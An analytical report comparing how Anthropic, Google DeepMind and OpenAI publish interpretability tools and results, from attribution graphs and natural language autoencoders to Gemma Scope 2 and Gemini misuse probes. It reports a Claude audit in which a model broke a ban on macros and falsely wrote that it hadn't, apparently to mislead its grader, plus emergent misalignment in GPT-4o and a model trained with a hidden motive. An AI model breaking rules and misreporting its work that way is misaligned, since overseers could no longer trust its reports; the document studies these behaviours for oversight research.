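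The other experiment concerned Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Haiku represents a concept separately from the language of its answer. Gemma's graph for a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport likewise contained separate groups of features for basketball and Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Spanish group, Gemma continued in English and still wrote about basketball, although it wrongly placed Jordan on the Boston Celtics.

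This was not independent confirmation, because Lindsey and Ameisen also co-wrote the circuit-tracer paper. EleutherAI released its own library, Attribute, and Goodfire built one for internal use. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode published a joint review, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025).

The joint review concludes that the new implementations reproduced many of the original findings and confirms the two-step route in Gemma, again alongside a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. It also says that the behaviours studied in small models, and the mechanisms behind them, are often less "exciting" than those in Haiku. Several of its examples have no counterpart in the Claude paper. Llama-3.2-1b, for instance, has features that track where a clause ends. These help determine how the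 model interprets a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or with "was discarded". Changing those features changed the continuation.

The small models differ most clearly from the published account of Haiku in how they rhyme. To find a word that rhymes with "bent", they appear to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with a few dedicated "-ent" features. The reviewers don't know whether the models work this way or whether the transcoder has split one feature into several. They report no case in which a small model chose its rhyme before starting the line. Their examples also don't cover Haiku's refusals, its resistance to inventing facts or its misleading accounts of its own reasoning, which matter more for safety than recalling state capitals. Hanna and colleagues wrote in November that nobody had yet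 used circuits to study such behaviours systematically. It would be wrong to call these gaps failed replications, because a model with one or two billion parameters may lack the behaviour altogether, and in most cases it isn't clear that anyone looked.

Goodfire's study of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, is a better test of the method because Hanna and other researchers had already analysed the same behaviour by different means. The model has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The transcoder produced readable features that helped with the task, but the results differed from the earlier analysis. Many features responded only to a narrow range of years, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help in finding a larger number. The reviewers think the narrowness probably arises because transcoder training rewards explanations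 that use few features at a time.

The researchers found a similar problem with addition. Earlier research suggests that language models place numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs instead show what looks like a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. A transcoder can give the right output for every sum and still break up the structure that produced it. Part of the difficulty is that each graph covers one prompt. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but researchers have to compare many prompts to see the general rule for x + y.

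In many graphs, the error nodes were so prominent that the reviewers couldn't follow the circuit. Unfortunately, they don't give a success rate to compare with Anthropic's one in four. With an open model, someone could measure one by fixing a list of prompts in advance and counting the successes.

The collaboration also produced results that would help a group decide which transcoders to train. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, says that four teams split the work of building and comparing eleven types. The main choice is between cross-layer transcoders and simpler per-layer ones, which predict only their own layer's output. A cross-layer feature needs a separate set of output weights for its own layer and every later one. In a 26-layer model such as Gemma-2-2b, that makes 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 blocks of output weights, compared with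 26 for the per-layer design, or 13.5 times as many for the same number of features.

To compare designs, the teams used a replacement score, the share of a graph's influence that comes from the prompt's words rather than from error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders scored higher than simpler ones with about the same number of parameters, but not dramatically so. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a transcoder to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The mismatch fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Negative results like this one save other groups money, because just storing the activations for a billion tokens of text from a one-billion-parameter Llama takes more than 130 terabytes.

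### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that does without graphs and feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe activations in sentences. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two altered copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the activations h at one word and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to produce the activations again. If ĥ is its attempt and h̄ is the average activation, the score is

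score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation.

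They then returned to the carrot couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. Finding planning with a different method in a different model makes the earlier result more credible. But several researchers worked on both studies, and neither model is open.

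In the most convincing case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language long before Claude switched to it, as if the user were a native speaker of that language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This was a real test of the descriptions, because the researchers might have found nothing. Outsiders can't check the result because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's training data.

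Anthropic also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor with an NLA and no access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions include fabrications. One description of the couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text stayed about as common throughout training. They also found that claims about the text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. Readers can easily check a quotation against the prompt, but they have no such check for a description of what a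 model suspected or intended, which is the kind of claim Anthropic most wants to make in its safety audits.

### The trained weights

The paper says that Anthropic released training code and trained NLAs for popular open models, and the files support this. kitft's *NLA Models*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains eight sets of weights: a verbalizer and a reconstructor each for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The account appears to belong to Kit Fraser-Taliente, one of the paper's lead authors, and Neuronpedia describes the two pairs hosted on its site as trained by Anthropic.

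The documentation is good, at least for the smallest pair. The model card for kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* links to code for training and using the model, names the two public datasets, and gives a reconstruction score of 0.752 on text from the training set. The licence is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification.

This was a fuller release than the one for circuit tracing. It came out with the paper rather than nine weeks later, and Anthropic's researchers had trained the artefacts themselves. The largest supported model had 70 billion parameters, while circuit-tracer had started with models of one and two billion, so the weak results from the joint review could be blamed on the models' small size. Few people can run a 70-billion-parameter verbalizer at home, but *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) offers free access to the Llama pair and the larger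 Gemma pair through Neuronpedia, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour.

Outsiders have started to build on the release, mostly in informal posts. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, ceselder reports training an NLA for a newer Qwen model and raising its reconstruction score from 53% to about 78%. This suggests the method works without Anthropic's involvement, although a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* used the released weights to write the starting descriptions for a new NLA, whereas Anthropic had used Claude. Lin and Chanin fed SAE features to the Gemma verbalizer and got passable labels for some of them, though they say they have no idea why this works.

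On the release checklist, the studies and tools compare as follows.

| Item | Haiku study, March 2025 | circuit-tracer on Gemma-2-2b, 2025 | NLAs for Claude, May 2026 | NLAs for open models, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | Yes | Yes, in workshop proceedings | Yes | Model cards, plus the Claude paper |
| Full method | Yes, in a companion paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code | None at first, then a new implementation | Yes | Training code for open models | Yes |
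| Trained artefacts | Graphs to browse, no transcoder weights | Yes, from Google DeepMind and the Fellows | None | Yes, eight sets of weights |
| Weights of the studied model | None | Yes, from Google | None | Yes, from Alibaba, Google and Meta |
| Model's training data | None | None | None | None, but the Qwen NLA's own data are public |
| Negative results | Success on about a quarter of prompts | Failed designs and unreadable graphs, in the joint review | False claims and failed steering | Warnings about false claims |

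### Whether tool releases have become usual

Circuit tracing, NLAs and the J-lens of July 2026 all came with public code that runs on other developers' models, and Neuronpedia hosted all three. Before 2025, Anthropic mostly described its tools and left outsiders to rebuild them, as with Garcon and the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic now normally releases tools for its most prominent new methods. This looks more like a habit than a rule, since Anthropic doesn't seem to have promised it and two Fellows on a temporary programme did much of the work on the first release.

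The published work also has gaps. In 2025 Anthropic researchers extended attribution graphs to explain attention, which the original method holds fixed. The joint review noted in August of that year that nobody had reproduced the extension on an open model. OpenMOSS, an outside group, later supplied a version of circuit tracing that includes attention, which Neuronpedia now offers. In this line of work, Anthropic has published no trained artefacts for any Claude model, even where it has published the same type for Llama.

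This kind of release poses little risk to a company with a commercial model to protect. Code that runs on Gemma reveals nothing about Claude's weights, and other people's experiments, such as the comparison of eleven transcoders, can improve the tools that Anthropic uses itself. The releases are still useful to outsiders, but they are weak evidence of how much Anthropic would share if sharing carried more commercial risk.

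The NLAs released for Gemma and Llama can help outsiders judge claims about Claude indirectly. In its audit of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic examined a training task that forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. The NLA descriptions suggested that it meant to mislead whatever was grading the work. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun that analysis, but an outsider could train Gemma or Llama to break a rule in the same way, with and without a motive to deceive, and count how often the released NLAs describe a motive that isn't there. Lin and Chanin have asked for volunteers to build reliable tests of NLAs that are hard to game.

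## Google DeepMind: open tools for Gemma, limits on Gemini

Google DeepMind makes two families of language models. Gemini is the flagship, and Google keeps its weights secret. Gemma models are smaller, and anyone can download their weights. Unlike Anthropic, which has no open-weight models, DeepMind can publish interpretability tools and results for a model of its own that outsiders already have.

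A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on an open model is also less sensitive to publish. An SAE for Claude would reveal the model's width, but anyone can already read Gemma's width from its files. The drawback of studying Gemma is that the findings may not hold for Gemini, and only Google can check.

### Two suites of tools for Gemma

Google DeepMind released the first Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, in 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of its successor, credits the first release with enabling research on hallucination, on finding secret knowledge in a model and on training safer models. The first version of the circuit-tracer library took its Gemma transcoders from Gemma Scope, and ARENA, a course for people entering AI safety research, used it for teaching.

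Gemma Scope 2 came out on 19 December 2025 and covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. The lab believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

Most of the suite consists of SAEs and transcoders, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe in detail. Many of the transcoders are skip-transcoders. An ordinary transcoder has to imitate an MLP layer using its features alone, although part of what such a layer does is linear, meaning that a fixed table of numbers could do it. A skip-transcoder adds that table:

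ŷ = W·f + b + S·x

Here x is the layer's input, f is the list of feature activities, W holds the feature directions, b is a constant, and ŷ is the predicted output. The skip table, S, handles the linear part, so the features only have to handle the rest. Skip-transcoders predicted the layers' outputs more accurately, and their attribution graphs needed fewer features to account for the same share of influence.

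The coverage is unusually thorough. Each layer has 12 SAEs, in two sizes and two levels of sparsity at each of three places: the attention output, the MLP output, and the running total that passes from one layer to the next. Each layer also has eight transcoders, four with the skip table and four without. The team made one set for the base model, which has learned only to predict text, and another for the chat model, so every layer of every model size has 40 trained artefacts. Four layers in each model have a wider choice, including SAEs with about a million features.

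Coverage is thinner for cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. DeepMind trained them only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and the widest has about half a million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku. For the larger models, outsiders get separate transcoders for each layer and tools that span four layers. On the 1-billion-parameter model, McDougall and colleagues confirmed Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders generally give simpler graphs than single-layer ones.

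### Gaps in the recipe

Gemma Scope 2 does better on most of the release checklist than anything Anthropic has published about Claude. The write-up and model weights are public. The trained artefacts have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows any use that gives credit. Neuronpedia hosts an interactive demo, and the team's post, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, links to a tutorial notebook. The paper credits McDougall with leading the release of "code and weights", but the release does not appear to include the training code.

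Without the training code, anyone who wants to make a similar suite for another model has to work from the paper, which gives the learning rate, batch size, starting values and warm-up schedule. McDougall and colleagues refer readers to the 2024 report for settings that hadn't changed. They say they used Matryoshka training, which nests small SAEs inside larger ones, but the main text doesn't give the formula.

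The formula for the main sparsity penalty also seems to contain a slip. If A is the number of active features and T is the target number, the SAE's training objective is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2/T) · (A − T)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The older penalty was simply λA, which pushes the number of active features down with a constant strength of λ. McDougall and colleagues explain that the factor 2/T makes the new penalty push about as hard as the old one when A is twice the target. But the slope of the new penalty is 4λ(A − T)/T, which equals 4λ at that point. A factor of 1/(2T) would have given λ exactly.

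This may be only a loose use of "roughly", or the code may differ from the formula. Either way, someone who reused λ from an older recipe could get a penalty four times too strong at that point. Anthropic made a similar error in its January 2025 recipe, but its readers had no finished SAEs to use instead. Most users of Gemma Scope 2 will never train an SAE, so the slip probably won't affect them.

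Google has not released Gemma 3's training data. The team trained the SAEs on text from the same distribution, so outsiders can't rerun that training exactly or trace a feature back to the data. The conversations used for the chat versions are more open, since their prompts come from two public datasets and the Gemma models wrote the replies.

### Why outsiders depend on a lab for this

Storing 110 petabytes would take 5,500 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. The trained artefacts have a trillion parameters, which at four bytes each take up four terabytes and fit on one drive. Releasing these artefacts therefore saves outsiders nearly all of the expense, while releasing only the code would have saved them very little.

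McDougall and colleagues also had to split the parameters of the multi-layer tools across many processors and use special software that skips inactive features. Even so, training took so much computation that they started the tools from SAEs and transcoders they had already trained. Joining the single-layer tools together produced many near-duplicate features, so they developed a way to filter these out first.

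Few nonprofits or university groups could afford to build such a suite, even if they had the expertise, but they can use one that DeepMind has built. This division of labour is probably good for the field overall, but it gives DeepMind a lot of influence over what outsiders study. The tools make Gemma attractive to researchers even when it isn't the best model for their question. If the SAEs at some layer miss a concept, a small group can train a replacement for that layer but not for the whole family. And if DeepMind doesn't make a suite for a later generation of Gemma, research on that generation may have to rely on cheaper methods.

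That is a realistic possibility, because the team was already somewhat less enthusiastic about SAEs when it released the new ones.

### Negative results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the interpretability team published a result that counted against its main line of research. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised to get past a model's safety training. They wanted a practical task that could be described without mentioning interpretability.

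The usual tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations x and computes a score, w·x + b. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that harmful requests get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. Smith and colleagues compared this probe with probes that used only one or a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

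They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with disguises that had not appeared in training. Some harmless requests also contained alarming text, for instance by asking only how many words were in it. The results were clear:

- Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests.
- Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't even fit the training examples.
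- Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also ran linear probes on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of on x itself. These probes did worse on unfamiliar requests too. The reconstruction uses all of the active features, so this result suggests that the SAE probes didn't fail only because they were limited to a few. Some of the relevant information seems to be in the part of the activations that the SAE can't reproduce.

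SAEs did help the researchers notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in their formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The researchers corrected this before the final comparison, which made the test slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data.

An outsider could repeat most of this work because it used Gemma 2 9B, the public Gemma Scope SAEs and prompts mostly from public datasets, although one test source was an internal set of chat data. A separate academic study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), supports the conclusion. It found that simple methods could match SAEs at tasks where SAEs had initially looked promising, such as finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data. Two members of DeepMind's team co-wrote the study, so it isn't fully independent, but it was peer reviewed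 and its code is public. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", which disappeared when they looked harder for a good alternative method.

Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising basic SAE research, at least for now. They speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still recommended them for exploring puzzling behaviour. They based the decision on negative results from several other groups, the scarcity of clear successes, and their own experiment on harmful intent, which would be weak grounds by itself.

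The notes also improved the next release. The team had trained the first Gemma Scope's chat SAEs on ordinary text formatted as user messages. Smith and colleagues found that real conversations worked better, and that it was enough to train an existing SAE a little further on them. Gemma Scope 2 uses this method. Smith and colleagues also warned that average interpretability scores can hide features that are active very often but make little sense. Gemma Scope 2 adds a penalty on such features, which removed all those active more than 10% of the time.

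This is a good example of openness about failure, since the team published the results even though it didn't think they suited a paper. But Google risked little by publishing them, because disappointing results for a research method don't make a product look bad or help a competitor build one.

Nine months later, in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team repeated that it had deprioritised basic research on SAEs and said it hoped the suite would still be useful to others. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, leads the team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team no longer aims for a complete account of how a model works. It now looks for methods that help with a specific safety problem and tests them on measurable tasks.

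Some newer work builds on Anthropic's releases. A 2026 post listed on Nanda's Alignment Forum page introduces the R-lens, which modifies Anthropic's J-lens to try to get clearer results in a model's earlier layers. It isn't clear how much of this is DeepMind's own work, since Nanda often writes with researchers from elsewhere.

### Probes on Gemini

DeepMind has also published interpretability work on Gemini itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The research informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

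Probes suit this job because they cost little to run. They use activations that Gemini computes anyway, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that does the same job. Checking every request with a second language model might double the cost of running Gemini.

The difficulty was very long prompts. A standard probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose that ten tokens in a million-token prompt each score 8 and the rest score 0. The average is 80 / 1,000,000, or 0.00008, so the probe will almost certainly miss them. The researchers' preferred design instead slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt and keeps the highest result:

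score = max over all windows of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned measure of how much weight to give that token. In the example, the window that contains the ten suspicious tokens scores 8, however long the prompt is. The researchers trained both probes only on shorter prompts. In long prompts, the averaging probe missed 99% of attacks and the new design missed 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

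The researchers got their lowest error by combining the two approaches. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and faster version of Gemini. The error bars were wide, so it is uncertain whether the combination is better than Flash alone.

In general terms, Kramár and colleagues disclosed the probes' designs, training settings, dataset sizes and error rates. They withheld Gemini's weights and apparently the prompts, some of which came from Google's users and had personal information removed. Apart from commercial secrecy, security is a good reason for this, because an attacker with the model and the probe could look for requests that the probe misses. The researchers acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

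An outsider can still check whether the published numbers are consistent, and they aren't entirely. The main measure is a weighted average of nine error rates. According to the text, false alarms on ordinary requests have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. When Flash does the job alone, its error rates add up to 1.0 percentage points on the two sets of ordinary requests, 33.76 on the two sets of security questions and 57.54 on the five sets of attacks. This gives two possible results:

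- with a weight of 5 for missed attacks, (50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.76 + 5 × 57.54) / 129 = 3.14%
- with a weight of 2 for missed attacks, (50 × 1.0 + 2 × 33.76 + 2 × 57.54) / 114 = 2.04%

The published figure is 2.04%, and the other classifiers' figures also fit a weight of 2, apart from small rounding differences. The difference may come from the alternative weightings in the paper's appendix. It affects the ranking, because one version of the new probe has a higher published error than Gemini 2.5 Pro but would have a lower one under the stated weights. Kramár and colleagues write that this probe beats all the language models, but Flash does better under both weightings. They also give the share of requests passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

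These look like ordinary mistakes in a complicated paper, and they don't undermine the main finding about long prompts, which rests on a very large difference. But outsiders can't work out which figures are right without the code or the data.

Kramár and colleagues also tested the probes on an open model, Gemma 2 9B, using public datasets on subjects such as ethics and news. They measured the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The best probes reached about 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a standard linear method. Outsiders can repeat this test, but it doesn't cover the paper's most important claim. The training and test examples were of the same kind, and in that setting an existing design did as well as the new ones. An outsider would have to build a new dataset and try the probes on an open model to check the result on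 long prompts.

The three pieces of work compare as follows on the release checklist.

| Item | SAE probing notes, March 2025 | Gemma Scope 2, December 2025 | Gemini probes, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | Informal notes | Yes | Yes |
| Full method | Mostly | Mostly, with some details left to the 2024 report | Mostly, with inconsistent figures |
| Code | Unclear | Tutorial notebook, apparently no training code | Pseudocode for two designs |
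| Trained artefacts | The 2024 SAEs | Yes, 40 or more per layer | Apparently none |
| Weights of the studied model | Yes, Gemma 2 | Yes, Gemma 3 | None for Gemini |
| Model's training data | None, but most test prompts are public | None, but the chat prompts are public | None |
| Negative results | The main finding | Duplicate features in multi-layer tools | Weakness against attackers who adapt |

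### The six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

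The scientists also described restrictions that could matter more for interpretability. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers with sensitive information about Gemini could not be published at all. Interpretability research on Gemini could easily fall into that group, since it aims to find out what happens inside the model.

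According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind responded that the rules save researchers wasted effort by telling them early on which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The first point is reasonable, but the second doesn't answer the complaint, because the total doesn't show how many papers the company delayed or refused. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that the decision marked the end of an era of openness. She was reacting to the newspaper's report, so her comment isn't further evidence that the report was right.

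These accounts and DeepMind's reply don't make clear whether interpretability papers count as "strategic". The publication record suggests that the six-month embargo doesn't apply to all of them. The Gemma Scope 2 paper cites research from October 2025 and came out in December. Kramár and colleagues list web pages they visited in October and November 2025 and cite a paper from January 2026, the month their own paper appeared. They may have updated the references during a longer wait, but a six-month gap between finishing the work and publishing it seems unlikely.

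The Gemini probes paper is the more informative case because it shows that DeepMind will sometimes approve work that reports weaknesses in a safeguard for Google's flagship model. But this paper would have been easier to approve because the method makes Gemini safer, the paper compares Gemini only with other Google models, and the results reveal little about how to build a competitor. A study that found signs of deception in Gemini, or showed that Claude was easier to monitor, would be a harder test of the policy. Outsiders would probably not know if DeepMind had blocked such a study.

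## OpenAI: occasional releases and reports of unpublished work

OpenAI has released the most material when studying models it doesn't sell. Its main interpretability papers came with weights or trained tools for GPT-2 and small research models, but not for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

### Sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose weights were already public, and on GPT-4, a closed commercial model. The largest GPT-4 SAE had 16 million features.

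Gao and colleagues' SAEs keep only the k most active features for each token and set the rest to zero. The method is easier to reuse because training needs no sparsity penalty. Someone who wants 32 active features can set k to 32 instead of finding the right penalty strength by trial and error. Gao and colleagues also reduced the number of dead features. Up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, but only 7% did in the 16-million-feature SAE.

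For GPT-2, OpenAI released the code, a full suite of trained SAEs and a viewer for browsing features, so outsiders can rerun the analysis on the same model. For GPT-4, it released only the viewer.

This matters for the paper's less flattering results, which concern GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On a more common measure, the same SAE scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues explain that this measure is too generous because it compares using the SAE with deleting the layer's output.

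They also fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, where n is the number of features:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 means the SAE does no better than guessing the average activation. With 16 million features and k = 32, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. The second term doesn't depend on n, so under the formula about a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained however large the SAE became. That would be an important limit on the method, but outsiders can't check it without GPT-4's activations. They could fit the same kind of formula to GPT-2, though Gao and colleagues found that error falls more slowly with SAE size in larger models.

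### Persona features in GPT-4o

The 2025 work started from a discovery by Jan Betley and other researchers outside OpenAI. After they trained GPT-4o further on examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice. When a user needed money quickly, a version of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

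Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in four steps:

1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o.
2. Run 44 test prompts through the model before and after the harmful training, and rank the features by how much their activity rose.
3. Steer with each of the top 1,000 features. Keep those that make the original model misbehave when amplified and make the misaligned model behave better when suppressed.
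4. Read the texts that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features remained. The most effective one, which the researchers called "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an unrestricted character. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but the behavioural test showed no misalignment until that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

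The paper gives the SAE's training settings and the templates for generating the bad advice, and it links to a public repository with details of data preparation. It also reports cases where its explanation didn't fit. Training on human-written answers made GPT-4o somewhat incoherent and sometimes apparently malicious, but the toxic persona feature was not very active, so the researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect. The paper doesn't mention releasing the SAE, and GPT-4o's weights are closed.

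*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* later appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Unlike Anthropic's studies of Claude, it was reviewed by independent referees, but they presumably couldn't inspect GPT-4o's internals either.

OpenAI used the SAE again in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), which described features that became less active after the harmful training. Increasing the activation of one of them brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model tested. The post lists the features' labels and associated words, but outsiders can't look up the features themselves.

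Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, introduced a cheaper way to choose which features to steer. It needs only one model and estimates how much each feature contributed to a bad answer:

contribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activations, ā is their average, and g measures how the loss on that answer changes as the activations change. A feature scores highly if it was unusually active and its activity made the bad answer more likely. The researchers subtract the feature's score for a good answer to the same prompt. When they ranked features using this score, more of the top 100 affected behaviour than when they ranked them by change in activity. The post describes the method in enough detail for outsiders to use it on an open model, but doesn't name the models studied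 or mention any release of code or SAEs.

Outsiders have replicated the basic persona result. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication on small Llama and Qwen models, where newly trained SAEs contained features for villains and gaslighting. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. Harmful training also suppressed features related to the assistant's identity, which agrees with OpenAI's December post.

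Vetter and colleagues then searched a million documents from an open training corpus for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for GPT-4o, because its training text is undisclosed. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on that text but used a different, public dataset to interpret the features.

### Small models built to be readable

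In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the tangle that SAEs are meant to undo. In an ordinary, "dense" network, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron has a huge number of connections. The researchers trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

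They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while it still performed well. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another registered its type, and an attention head copied the type to the end of the string.

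The researchers tested their account of a circuit for closing brackets by predicting an error. The model determines whether a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. If each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The researchers predicted that the model would therefore mistake a long nested list for an unnested one, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is better evidence for the account than a tidy diagram, because a wrong account would probably have led to a wrong prediction.

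OpenAI released the weights and pruned circuits for every sparse model in the experiments, along with code for displaying the circuits. Outsiders can use these to check the bracket result directly. The release statement doesn't list the training code, the Python dataset or the dense models, so anyone checking the 16-fold difference may have to train a dense model first.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used one of OpenAI's released models to test whether single weights have understandable functions. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights did, far more than in dense models.

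Purpose-built models seem easier to release. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, so its weights are of little use to a competitor. But for the same reason, OpenAI is unlikely ever to sell one, and Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to make frontier models fully interpretable. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day.

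The researchers propose linking sparse models to ordinary dense ones with a "bridge", a set of maps that translate between the two models' activations. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to a small dense model, which became much more likely to choose the wrong mark. They suggest using bridges to study narrow but important behaviour in frontier models, such as deception. OpenAI would probably be much less willing to release a bridge to a commercial model, because the bridge would reveal that model's width and the sparse model would imitate some of its computation. OpenAI could instead build bridges or SAEs for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, much as DeepMind did for Gemma.

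| Item | GPT-2 small, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 | GPT-4o personas, 2025 | Weight-sparse models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | Yes | Yes | Yes, peer reviewed | Yes |
| Full method | Yes | Yes for the SAE, but not for the model | Yes for the SAE, but not for the model | Yes |
| Code | Yes | The same SAE code | Data preparation | Circuit viewer, no training code listed |
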